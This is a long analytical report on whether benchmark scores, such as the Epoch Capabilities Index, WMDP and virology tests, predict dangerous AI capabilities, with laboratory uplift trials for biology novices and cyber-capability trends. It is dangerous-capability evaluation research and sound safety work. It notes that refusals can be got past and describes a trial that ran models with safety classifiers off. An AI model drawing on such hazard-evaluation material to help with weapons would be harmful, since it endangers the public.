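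The calculation depends on the middle model not being unusually good at either benchmark. If B tested programming and the middle model's developer had focused on programming, the model might score 50 percent on B instead of 27. B would then seem only 20 points harder than A, and the new model would seem only 30 points better than the old one. The real fit combines many such links, so these errors partly cancel out. But some pairs of benchmarks share few models or none, and where most of the linking models come from one developer, that developer's strengths can distort the estimated difficulties.

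Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared prediction errors. They left out models with three or fewer benchmark results. The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Epoch therefore fixes two models as reference points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

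Slopes vary considerably between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The two are equally difficult, but raising a model's score from 20 to 80 percent takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The current version of the index also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, much as factor analysis gives each test its own error.

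### The evidence for one dimension

The formula explains 86 percent of the variance in all the scores that Ho and colleagues used, but much of that is variation in difficulty between benchmarks. A stricter test is how well it predicts the differences between models on a single benchmark. There it explained an average of 71 percent of the variance for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent for those with more than 40. All these scores were used to fit the formula, so its predictions for unseen scores would probably be somewhat worse.

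Correlations between benchmarks also suggest a general factor. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models and so are less sensitive to saturation. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. The gap should be wider if the general factor mostly reflected agreement between similar tests.

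Epoch advises caution about these numbers for two reasons. First, some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and two random rankings of five models correlate at 0.7 or higher about 12 percent of the time. Second, the benchmarks cover different ranges of release dates. Results for METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks may well rank models from such a narrow range differently.

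Ho and colleagues also tested the index as a proxy for the time horizon, which takes long software tasks and human baselines to measure. They fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from the index on about 60 percent of the models and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85 percent of the variance. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75 percent, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62 percent.

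SWE-bench Verified, on which models fix bugs in real software projects, predicted time horizons less well than guessing the average. This is surprising, since the time-horizon tasks are also about software. It is another case in which a test that resembled the target was a poor proxy for it, although the number of models was small. Ho and colleagues split the models at random instead of by date, so the 85 percent does not show how well the index would predict the time horizons of a later generation.

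To check whether developers train for particular tests, they also compared nine benchmarks on which major developers had published results with ten on which those developers had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, on the paper's original scale, where the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. That is less than three months of progress, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. But this is an average over all models, so it could hide heavy training for the tests by one developer. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for tests more than others do. The index would then overstate what those models can do, which is the safer error in an inability argument.

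### A component that separates Claude from OpenAI's models

The one-dimensional formula's errors tended to differ by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, it predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

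Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for such patterns. The analysis includes only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. A model with several reasoning settings gets a single row with its best score on each benchmark. Each remaining gap is filled with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models.

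The first component explains about half of the variance. Its weights are all positive and similar in size, so it is a general factor, but it explains less than the 75 to 80 percent that several other studies found. The choice of data could explain the difference. This dataset leaves out old benchmarks and models tested on few benchmarks, which removes much of the range in ability, and it includes tests of vision and computer use that most earlier studies lacked.

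The second component is about as large as expected from random data of the same shape, so parallel analysis neither clearly supports nor rejects it. Seven benchmarks make up most of it.

| Benchmark | What models do | Weight on second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer | 0.35 |
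| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

Agentic tasks are at one end of the component, and vision and mathematics are at the other. The pattern was hard to interpret until a colleague of the analyst looked at the table and said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on the component are all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI. Both groups include reasoning models and older ones. GPT-5 is at the same end as GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not train to reason at length, so the component follows the developer more closely than the model's generation.

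There are reasons to doubt this finding. The ten models include two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three members of the GPT-4o family, which are hardly independent. The colleague supplied the label after seeing the weights, and it is easy to read meaning into seven numbers. The method of filling gaps could also exaggerate the pattern. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, its missing scores will be filled in largely from theirs. Finding the same pattern in a second dataset would be more convincing than a lower *p*-value on this one.

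### Software and mathematics in 2026

Epoch's domain indices, which cover later models, provide a partial check. They use many of the same benchmarks, so they are not independent evidence, but they do not depend on filled gaps or on a borderline component. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, Epoch takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, holds them fixed, and estimates a model's capability again from its mathematics scores alone, or its software scores alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. (The cyber index is built differently, since it adds benchmarks from outside the general one.)

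The software half of the pattern has lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude, including the latest as of May, scored higher in software engineering than their general index. They scored lower in mathematics, but that gap may be closing, as it was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Results on the hardest tier of FrontierMath changed more abruptly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent, while Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 88 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75 percent. Weakness at advanced mathematics had helped define the Claude component only months earlier.

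OpenAI then took the lead in mathematics again. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a general index of 166, a mathematics index of 170 and a software index of 164. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower on the general index, at 164, but higher on the software index, at 167. The two developers' models still differ in the direction that the component analysis suggested, by a few points each way. The gap varies by release, so a correction for "Claude models" that an evaluator estimated in 2025 could have been wrong by the following summer.

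### One ability, or many trained at once

In its analysis of the components, Epoch offers two explanations for why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores, "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which improves everything. In a contingent world, there are many separate abilities, each of which takes its own work to improve. They rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay to improve them all.

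Benchmark scores look much the same whether they reflect one ability or several, but a proxy works better if there is only one. If a single ability lies behind everything, almost any sound test will measure it and new training methods will not break the link to a dangerous task, so a low score would be strong evidence of inability. If the proxy and the dangerous task depend on separate abilities, the link lasts only as long as developers improve both at similar rates. The dangerous ability might fall behind the proxy because nobody pays to develop it. It might also get ahead, for instance if a developer trained its models intensively to run laboratory equipment for drug companies while their scores on written biology tests stayed flat. An inability argument fails only if the dangerous ability gets ahead, which a developer could cause for ordinary commercial reasons.

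Epoch treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy this data if general training improved everything. But they might buy it even if each purchase also helped with other tasks.

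Both explanations predict the correlations, so correlations alone cannot show which is right. Changing one kind of training and seeing which other scores change would help. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's CodeLlama is a rough example, since further training on code raised its programming score but lowered its MMLU score. That contradicts the strictest version of the deep explanation, at least for a small model. The rise in Claude's mathematics scores could have been equally informative, but outsiders do not know whether Anthropic trained specifically for mathematics.

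Epoch also proposes finding a benchmark of something unusual that has not leaked into training data, and checking whether it correlates with the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what developers trained on, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model. The well-known benchmarks are also a biased sample, because benchmarks on which the best models fail attract more attention. A harm-relevant task would be a good candidate for this test if developers deliberately avoid training on it. If scores on the task still rose with the general factor, the ability would have come from training on other things.

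### A proxy calibrated on one developer's models

Differences of a few index points can matter for safety, as an invented example with gaps of about the size that Epoch reports shows. Developer A's models score 4 points above their general index in mathematics and 2 points below it in agentic work. Developer B's score 1 point below their general index in mathematics and 3 points above it in agentic work.

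An evaluator uses a mathematics test as a proxy for a dangerous agentic task. The test has a difficulty of 150 and the task 165, both with a slope of 0.1. The evaluator considers a model dangerous if it succeeds at the task at least 20 percent of the time. Only developer A has allowed its models to attempt the task. Among those models, a 20 percent success rate on the task corresponds to a score of 67 percent on the test, so the evaluator clears any model that scores below 67 percent.

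| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the task when the test score is 67% | 20% | 40% |
| Test score at which success on the task reaches 20% | 67% | 43% |
| General index at which success on the task reaches 20% | 153 | 148 |
| General index at which the test score reaches 67% | 153 | 158 |

Developer B's models become dangerous at a test score of 43 percent, but the evaluator keeps clearing them until they reach 67 percent. Between those two scores, they gain ten points on the general index. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year. At that rate, the evaluator would clear dangerous models for eight or nine months.

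This is a shift in level, like the one in the biology quiz example, so the evaluator could not detect it from developer A's results. But the evaluator could get a warning without running the dangerous task, because B's models would do better on harmless agentic benchmarks than would be expected from their mathematics scores.

Calibrating on both developers' models helps only partly. With equal numbers from each, the threshold would be a test score of 55 percent, at which B's models would succeed at the task 29 percent of the time and A's 13 percent. B's models would also reach 29 percent if the proxy were the general index, calibrated on A's models alone. That is better than 40 percent because the error from B's weakness in mathematics is no longer added to the error from its strength in agentic work, but the general index still does not account for that strength.

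If the evaluator had instead calibrated the test on B's models and applied it to A's, the threshold would be 43 percent, and A's models would reach it while succeeding at the task only 8 percent of the time. The evaluator would be too strict with A, which is the safer error. The evaluator should therefore get harm-relevant results from each developer, especially those whose models are strongest in the skills the task needs and weakest in those the proxy measures. One or two trials per developer would be enough to reveal a gap of ten points. The evaluator would need to repeat them whenever a developer changes its priorities, which the FrontierMath results suggest can happen within half a year.

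### Why a domain index cannot show that a whole domain is speeding up

Epoch scales every domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If models were improving faster at software than at everything else, an evaluator could not detect it from the long-run trend, because the software index would not pull ahead of the general one.

This follows from keeping the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed. Suppose that between two generations the general index rises by 10 points. Scores on a typical benchmark go from 38 to 62 percent, while scores on a software benchmark go from 27 to 73 percent. On the S-shaped curve, the software scores move twice as far. The general fit has only one capability number for each model, so it can match the faster rise only by giving the software benchmark a steeper slope, 0.2 instead of 0.1. When Epoch estimates software capability from that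 benchmark, it divides the larger movement by the steeper slope and gets 10 points again, so the estimate doesn't show the faster progress in software.

A steep slope may therefore mean that a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, so that models go from failing most of them to passing most within a short time. It may also mean that the whole field is improving quickly at that kind of task.

Domain indices can show that one model or one developer has diverged from the rest. If one new model scored 88 percent on the software benchmark while others of its generation scored 73, its software index would be about 5 points higher than theirs. Epoch says that the indices can also show one-off jumps. They cannot show a steady acceleration that all developers share, which may matter more for safety because every model would become more dangerous relative to its general score. Measuring that acceleration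 requires a scale from outside the index, such as the time a skilled person needs for the same tasks, or repeated trials on an unchanged harm-relevant task.

### The index in November 2026

Epoch AI's *Overview* now counts 41 benchmarks in the index. In the autumn Epoch replaced its least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 changed by about one point on average, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

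As of November 11, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 174. The previous record was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June, and the earlier trend of 14 points a year would have raised that to about 168, so Fable 5.2 is well above the trend. Bogaart and colleagues note that this is a single data point. A higher general score does not by itself mean that the factor structure has changed, but any formula linking the index to a harm-relevant task must now extrapolate beyond the models used to fit it.

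Astra's own score had been 166 in Lee's analysis. Epoch estimates all scores together, so a model's score can change when Epoch adds other models' results, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. An evaluator who set a safety threshold on the index would have to tie the threshold to one version or recalculate it with every update. Anthropic has the same problem with its own version of the index, which it has used in a safety decision.

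The number of dimensions is still unsettled. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) cites the Claude component as a reason to fit four abilities instead of one, though only 6 percent of its table has data. Until there is enough data to fit several abilities, the single index will be least reliable for language models that are unlike the others. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. DeepSeek Coder 33B, built for programming, has an index of 96, compared with 105 for Meta's general-purpose Llama 2 34B, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. If a model's speciality were dangerous, a low general score would not be evidence that the model was safe.

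## Biology: a hazardous-knowledge test and trials in the laboratory

A general index could miss a speciality like dangerous biology, so evaluators also test for it directly. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. It is quick to run and needs no laboratory.

In 2024, WMDP scores followed general capability very closely. A more detailed analysis in 2026 linked the biology and chemistry questions to scientific knowledge and put agentic work on a separate factor. The two analyses differ in too many ways to show that the proxy has drifted away from the danger, although their results would fit that. A 2025 laboratory trial offers more direct evidence on the related question of whether models that do well on written biology tests also help beginners with laboratory work. At that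 time, they helped much less than their scores suggested.

### WMDP and the general factor in 2024

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to know which safety benchmarks measure something other than general capability. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MATH, and used the first principal component, which explained 70.8 percent of the variance, as their measure of general capability. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. They could also estimate training compute for 21 of the models.

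| Part of WMDP | Correlation with general factor, as printed | The same for accuracy | Correlation of accuracy with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −87.5% | +87.5% | +91.1% |
| Chemistry | −81.1% | +81.1% | +83.0% |
| Cybersecurity | −86.0% | +86.0% | +85.7% |

The minus signs appear because Ren and colleagues scored every test so that a higher number meant greater safety, and on WMDP they therefore counted correct answers against the model. A correlation of −87.5 percent means that more capable models know more hazardous biology. Reversing a ranking changes only the sign of a correlation, so the correlation between capability and accuracy is +0.875.

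That is about as high as the loadings of the twelve benchmarks used to compute the general factor. Those loadings must average roughly 0.84 for one component to explain 70.8 percent of the variance. WMDP was not one of the twelve, so the method did not guarantee that it would correlate with them. But the estimates are quite uncertain because they come from only 26 models. The 95 percent interval for biology runs from about 0.73 to 0.94, and the differences between the three subjects could easily be due to chance.

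This result is reassuring for someone worried about safetywashing, because a developer cannot improve its WMDP safety score just by making a model more capable. It is less reassuring for someone using WMDP as a proxy, because the biology questions ranked the models in this sample much as a general test would have, and so added little information about biology in particular. If a dangerous task also depends on general capability, WMDP would predict performance on it reasonably well, but so would MMLU.

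A low score can also have more than one cause. Ren and colleagues describe WMDP as a measure of how well developers suppress hazardous capabilities, for example by training a model to refuse or by "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. An inability argument needs to distinguish refusal from a lack of knowledge, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge, and a user who gets past the refusal can obtain it.

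Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations between benchmark scores and general capability whenever developers adopt new training methods, because the correlations may change. They suggest that ANLI, a language test built from questions that the best models of its day got wrong, may once have measured something distinct from general capability, although by 2024 the two correlated at 0.815. For WMDP, rechecking would mean repeating the analysis on reasoning models.

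### A separate factor for scientific knowledge in 2026

No one has published that repetition. The nearest thing is the four-ability version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from September 2026, which uses the item response formula for several abilities with non-negative loadings. The developers named each factor after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it.

| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
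|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP biology and chemistry, the science questions in GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index (freelance projects), SWE-Bench Pro (software repair), GBAEval |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ, mostly saturated |

The statistical model also includes nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts, so language models can be compared with people on each factor. The best language models are above every human group on scientific knowledge. Experts in the subject scored 60.5 percent on WMDP biology and 43.3 percent on WMDP chemistry, compared with 87.5 and 80.9 percent for the best model. Guessing alone gives 25 percent. After a correction for guessing, the chemistry experts knew about a quarter of the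 answers and the best model knew about three quarters.

On agentic work, the same models had only just reached the level of a skilled generalist by the summer of 2026. If a dangerous task depends mainly on agentic ability, WMDP scores would therefore make models look further ahead of people than they are. Similarly, every model released since 2023 is above the human groups on the four-factor model's scientific factor, which its developers attribute to the tests rewarding broad recall. Few chemists know all of chemistry, and they do not need to know it all to do research.

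The evidence for these four factors has serious gaps. The table is mostly empty, with about six scores for the average test-taker, so many combinations of abilities and loadings explain the scores equally well. Repeated runs of the fitting procedure produced two different sets of factors. The developers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and a committee at least as good as its members. They also assumed that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. All the runs found the same four factors only when both assumptions were included. Runs of a three-factor version still produced two different sets.

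Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups considerably lower on the agentic factor than the other six did. They also moved 18 older or smaller models, but left the scientific factor almost unchanged. The position of WMDP is therefore one of the more stable results. The comparison between models and people on agentic work is much less certain, and in those four runs the best models were close to passing every human group.

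The four-factor model predicted left-out scores much better than a single factor, so the additional abilities reflect real structure in the table of scores. But the table includes no laboratory tasks, and the agentic factor is based on freelance work and software tasks. A test that is separate from that factor can still predict how much a model can help someone in a laboratory.

### Why the two analyses do not show a change

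Both results could be true of the same models at the same time, although together they suggest that WMDP used to measure general capability and now measures only scientific knowledge.

For example, suppose that in 2024 models already had two abilities, one for knowledge and one for agentic work, correlated at 0.67. (Zhu found a correlation of that size between an agentic factor and another factor in 2026.) All twelve of Ren and colleagues' benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning or language, so suppose each loads 0.82 on the knowledge factor and zero on the agentic one. Any two benchmarks would then correlate at 0.67, the average that Ren and colleagues report. The first component would explain 70 percent of the variance, also as they report, and would correlate at 0.98 with the knowledge factor. It would look like a general factor but would contain no information about agentic ability beyond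 what the knowledge factor provides.

If WMDP biology loaded 0.89 on knowledge, it would correlate at 0.875 with this "general" factor. Its correlation with an agentic task that loads 0.8 on the agentic factor would be

0.89 × 0.67 × 0.8 = 0.48

and it would explain only 23 percent of the variance in that task. An analyst who added agentic benchmarks to the table would then discover two factors and find WMDP on one of them, even though nothing had happened to the models or the test. Ren and colleagues had no agentic benchmarks, and they extracted a single component, so they could not have found the second factor.

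The samples also differ. Ren and colleagues' models ranged from Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. If a later sample had only a third of that spread in general ability, range restriction alone would lower the test's correlation with the general factor from 0.875 to about 0.52. The 2026 table includes older models, much stronger ones, and people, and its four abilities may still share a general factor.

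The existing scores do not allow a fair comparison that uses one method and the same benchmarks for both periods. The eight benchmarks that most clearly define the legacy factor were last used on models from mid-2024 or earlier, and by then many models scored around 90 percent on most of them. Running them on current models would fill the gaps, but the tests are saturated. The evaluator would need harder anchor tests, which older models might fail completely.

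### Virology questions and novices at a computer

Answering a multiple-choice question about a hazardous fact is very different from doing laboratory work. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to be closer to that work. Its 322 questions ask what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, which people usually learn through practice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on the parts of the test they took. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialties in early 2025. By spring 2026, the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent.

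These scores are for a model working alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how much of that ability a person gains by using the model. Novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks at a computer, either with several models or with only the internet. Those with models did much better. On the virology test, they scored 27.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for novices without models and 22.2 percent for experts without models. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

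The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times. The effect is still large, but some of the comparisons behind it are weak. Only ten people took the written tests, each alternating between the two conditions. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time.

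Two further results suggest why scores might not carry over to the laboratory. First, models working alone often did better than novices who used them, so the novices did not get the full benefit of the models' ability. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2 percent and novices with models scored 25.3 percent. Second, models did not help novices on a long virology design exercise, the only one of the eight task sets where this happened. Novices with models scored 53.4 percent and those without scored 58.2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed the need to search for information, where models would have helped most. The organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is not very reliable.

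### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the first large trial in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience. Active Site gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and gave the other 76 access only to the internet. All of them worked on five tasks for eight weeks without instruction. Three core tasks together simulated the work of producing a virus, using low-risk materials. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

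Four of the people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of those without (6.6 percent). The table shows these results alongside the computer-based ones, which came from mostly the same generation of models.

| Measure | Novices with internet only | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
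| Laboratory: cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Laboratory: virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Laboratory: molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Active Site used models with their safety classifiers switched off, so safety filters do not explain the poor result. Lack of use does not explain it either, since participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people in the model group thought less of the models' help in the eighth week than in the second. Heavier users of the models were not clearly more successful at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check.

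There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked, and those who succeeded at cell culture did so about six days sooner. The steps are not independent evidence, since anyone who reaches a later step in a task has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that allows for this gave a probability of between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task, that language models helped people to progress. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that language models would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both slight harm and more than a doubling.

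The trial was too small to determine whether models helped. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates that occurred, one or two unusually good participants could have changed which group did better. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference makes a very large effect unlikely, but it doesn't show that the models were useless.

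### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions with the outcome. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with models |
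|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If 27 percent of the model group had succeeded, about 21 people would have done so instead of four, a difference far too large to be chance. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with a model's help, but they may have been closer on the relative benefit. Their two overall medians imply that models would make success 2.25 times as likely. The trial cannot rule this out, because the 95 percent interval for the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

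The virologists know the work best, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result. They overestimated what beginners could do even without models, so their error cannot have come only from trusting the benchmark scores. The error also shows how hard it is to set a danger threshold by judgement, since virologists asked what a given test score meant for a novice would probably have given estimates that were much too high.

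After learning the results, forecasters expected only small gains from better models. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7 percent if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11 percent if someone repeated it in 2030.

### Wrong advice and the models of 2026

A common explanation for the trial's result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that a person can learn only by doing the work. If that were the whole explanation, written tests would keep overstating the danger however much models improved, because even correct text would not supply the missing skill.

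In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND examined this by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on the planning stage of the cloning task, which is done entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this stage as having chosen the right materials. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials as well as the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people entered the practical stage with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

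The success rate at the practical stage was therefore as high as 41 percent, compared with the 21 percent that the original count implied. Lack of hands-on skill stopped fewer people than it had seemed to, and wrong advice from models stopped more. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32 percent of the group instead of 16 percent. That estimate is optimistic, because the people who spotted the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory, and it assumes that better advice would have reached everyone.

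Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they handle badly written questions better. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find a larger benefit, but they tested only the models' advice, not whether novices could follow it. As of December 2026, no known laboratory trial had measured how much 2026 models help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still relied on the Active Site trial and the computer-based study for its main evidence on novices.

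The reanalysis also gives reason to doubt that the written tests simply measured the wrong ability. Choosing materials depends on knowledge and reasoning, which biology benchmarks are supposed to measure, yet models that had beaten experts on such benchmarks gave novices bad advice on it. This may be partly because experts write the benchmark questions, using precise technical language and including the relevant details. A novice may leave out a detail without knowing that it matters, and may not recognise a wrong answer. A benchmark could reproduce this difficulty without laboratory work by using questions that beginners actually asked.

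### A gap between proxy and outcome

The trial shows that high scores on written tests overstated how much models helped novices in mid-2025. It doesn't show that the tests had become worse proxies, which would require evidence that the same scores once predicted laboratory results more accurately. No one had run a comparable trial on earlier models, so the gap between test scores and laboratory results may have existed from the start.

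The trial cannot show how strongly test scores and laboratory results are related. Participants could switch freely between models from three developers, so the trial produced one result for a mixture of models. The regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose needs a separate measure of uplift for each of several models with a range of scores. According to METR, adding another model to a trial is fairly simple once the participants are in place, and the whole trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated cost of one leading biology benchmark. But splitting 77 people among several models would make each result much less precise, unless the organisers recruited more.

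METR recommends repeating such trials about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. A repeat of the same size would detect only a large change. Suppose 6.6 percent of people again succeed with the internet alone. A trial would then need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 21.6 percent with models, the 15-point gain that METR gives as an example. It would need about 320 in each group to detect a doubling to 13.2 percent. A trial can detect smaller effects on intermediate steps because more people complete them, but progress through the steps matters for safety only if it eventually leads to success.

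The proxy scores were high but the measured help was small, so an evaluator who relied on the scores to judge an inability argument would have been too cautious. Developers were in roughly this position in 2025. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Benchmarks had supported inability arguments until models outscored experts.

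Treating the trial itself as a lasting proxy would be the more dangerous error. A developer who argued that a new model is safe because novices gained little from models in 2025 would be assuming either that the relation between benchmark scores and laboratory help has stayed the same, or that the new model is no better than the old ones in the respects that matter. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings give reason to doubt both. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and METR points out that participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. For example, forty percent of those with access never uploaded an image, although models could have helped them interpret what they saw.

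METR also suggests in its commentary that the trial is informative about threats other than novices making viruses, partly because benchmark scores are highly correlated across fields. This is an inference from the general factor to harm, and the trial is a reason to be careful with it. How much a model helps someone also depends on what that person asks, believes and can do, which models' benchmark scores don't measure.

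### Whether experts are the right people to test

Some critics reply that novices were the wrong group to study. Most untrained people would fail to make a biological weapon with or without a model, so a small benefit to them changes little. A trained biologist already has the practical skills, may lack only a piece of specialist knowledge, and can ask a precise question and reject a bad answer. On this view, if models make biological attacks possible for anyone, they will do so first for people with training, and a trial of novices will show it only later.

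The results on the virology test support part of this argument. Experts averaged 22 percent without models, so they have a lot to gain from a model that scores 55 percent or more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices. In 2026 Anthropic had biologists with doctorates write virology plans. Plans written with a model's help scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those written with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

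There are also reasons to keep testing novices. Far more people lack training in biology than have it, so even a low success rate among them could matter. Experts may also know how to find the same information without a model, which would make their uplift smaller even though their chance of success is higher. The Active Site trial found no sign that prior experience changed how much models helped with cell culture, but it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice, so it provides almost no evidence about experts.

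For a proxy, this is a question of measurement invariance across users. The same model, with the same test score, could give little help to a novice and a great deal to a virologist. A formula fitted to trials with novices would then underestimate the danger from trained users, and that error would undermine an inability argument. Correcting it would require laboratory trials that measure experts' uplift, and none is known. METR expects such trials to be considerably harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established task.

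## Cybersecurity: Claude Mythos Preview and scores above the trend

Evaluators can test for dangerous capabilities more often in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model can attack a simulated network without endangering anyone, and an attempt takes hours instead of weeks. By 2026, enough models had results for researchers to ask whether any of them was better at hacking than expected. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, prompted this question. Anthropic released it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software.

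Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. This residual is large, but it counts against a general proxy only if the model was not equally far ahead in other areas.

### Epoch's cyber index

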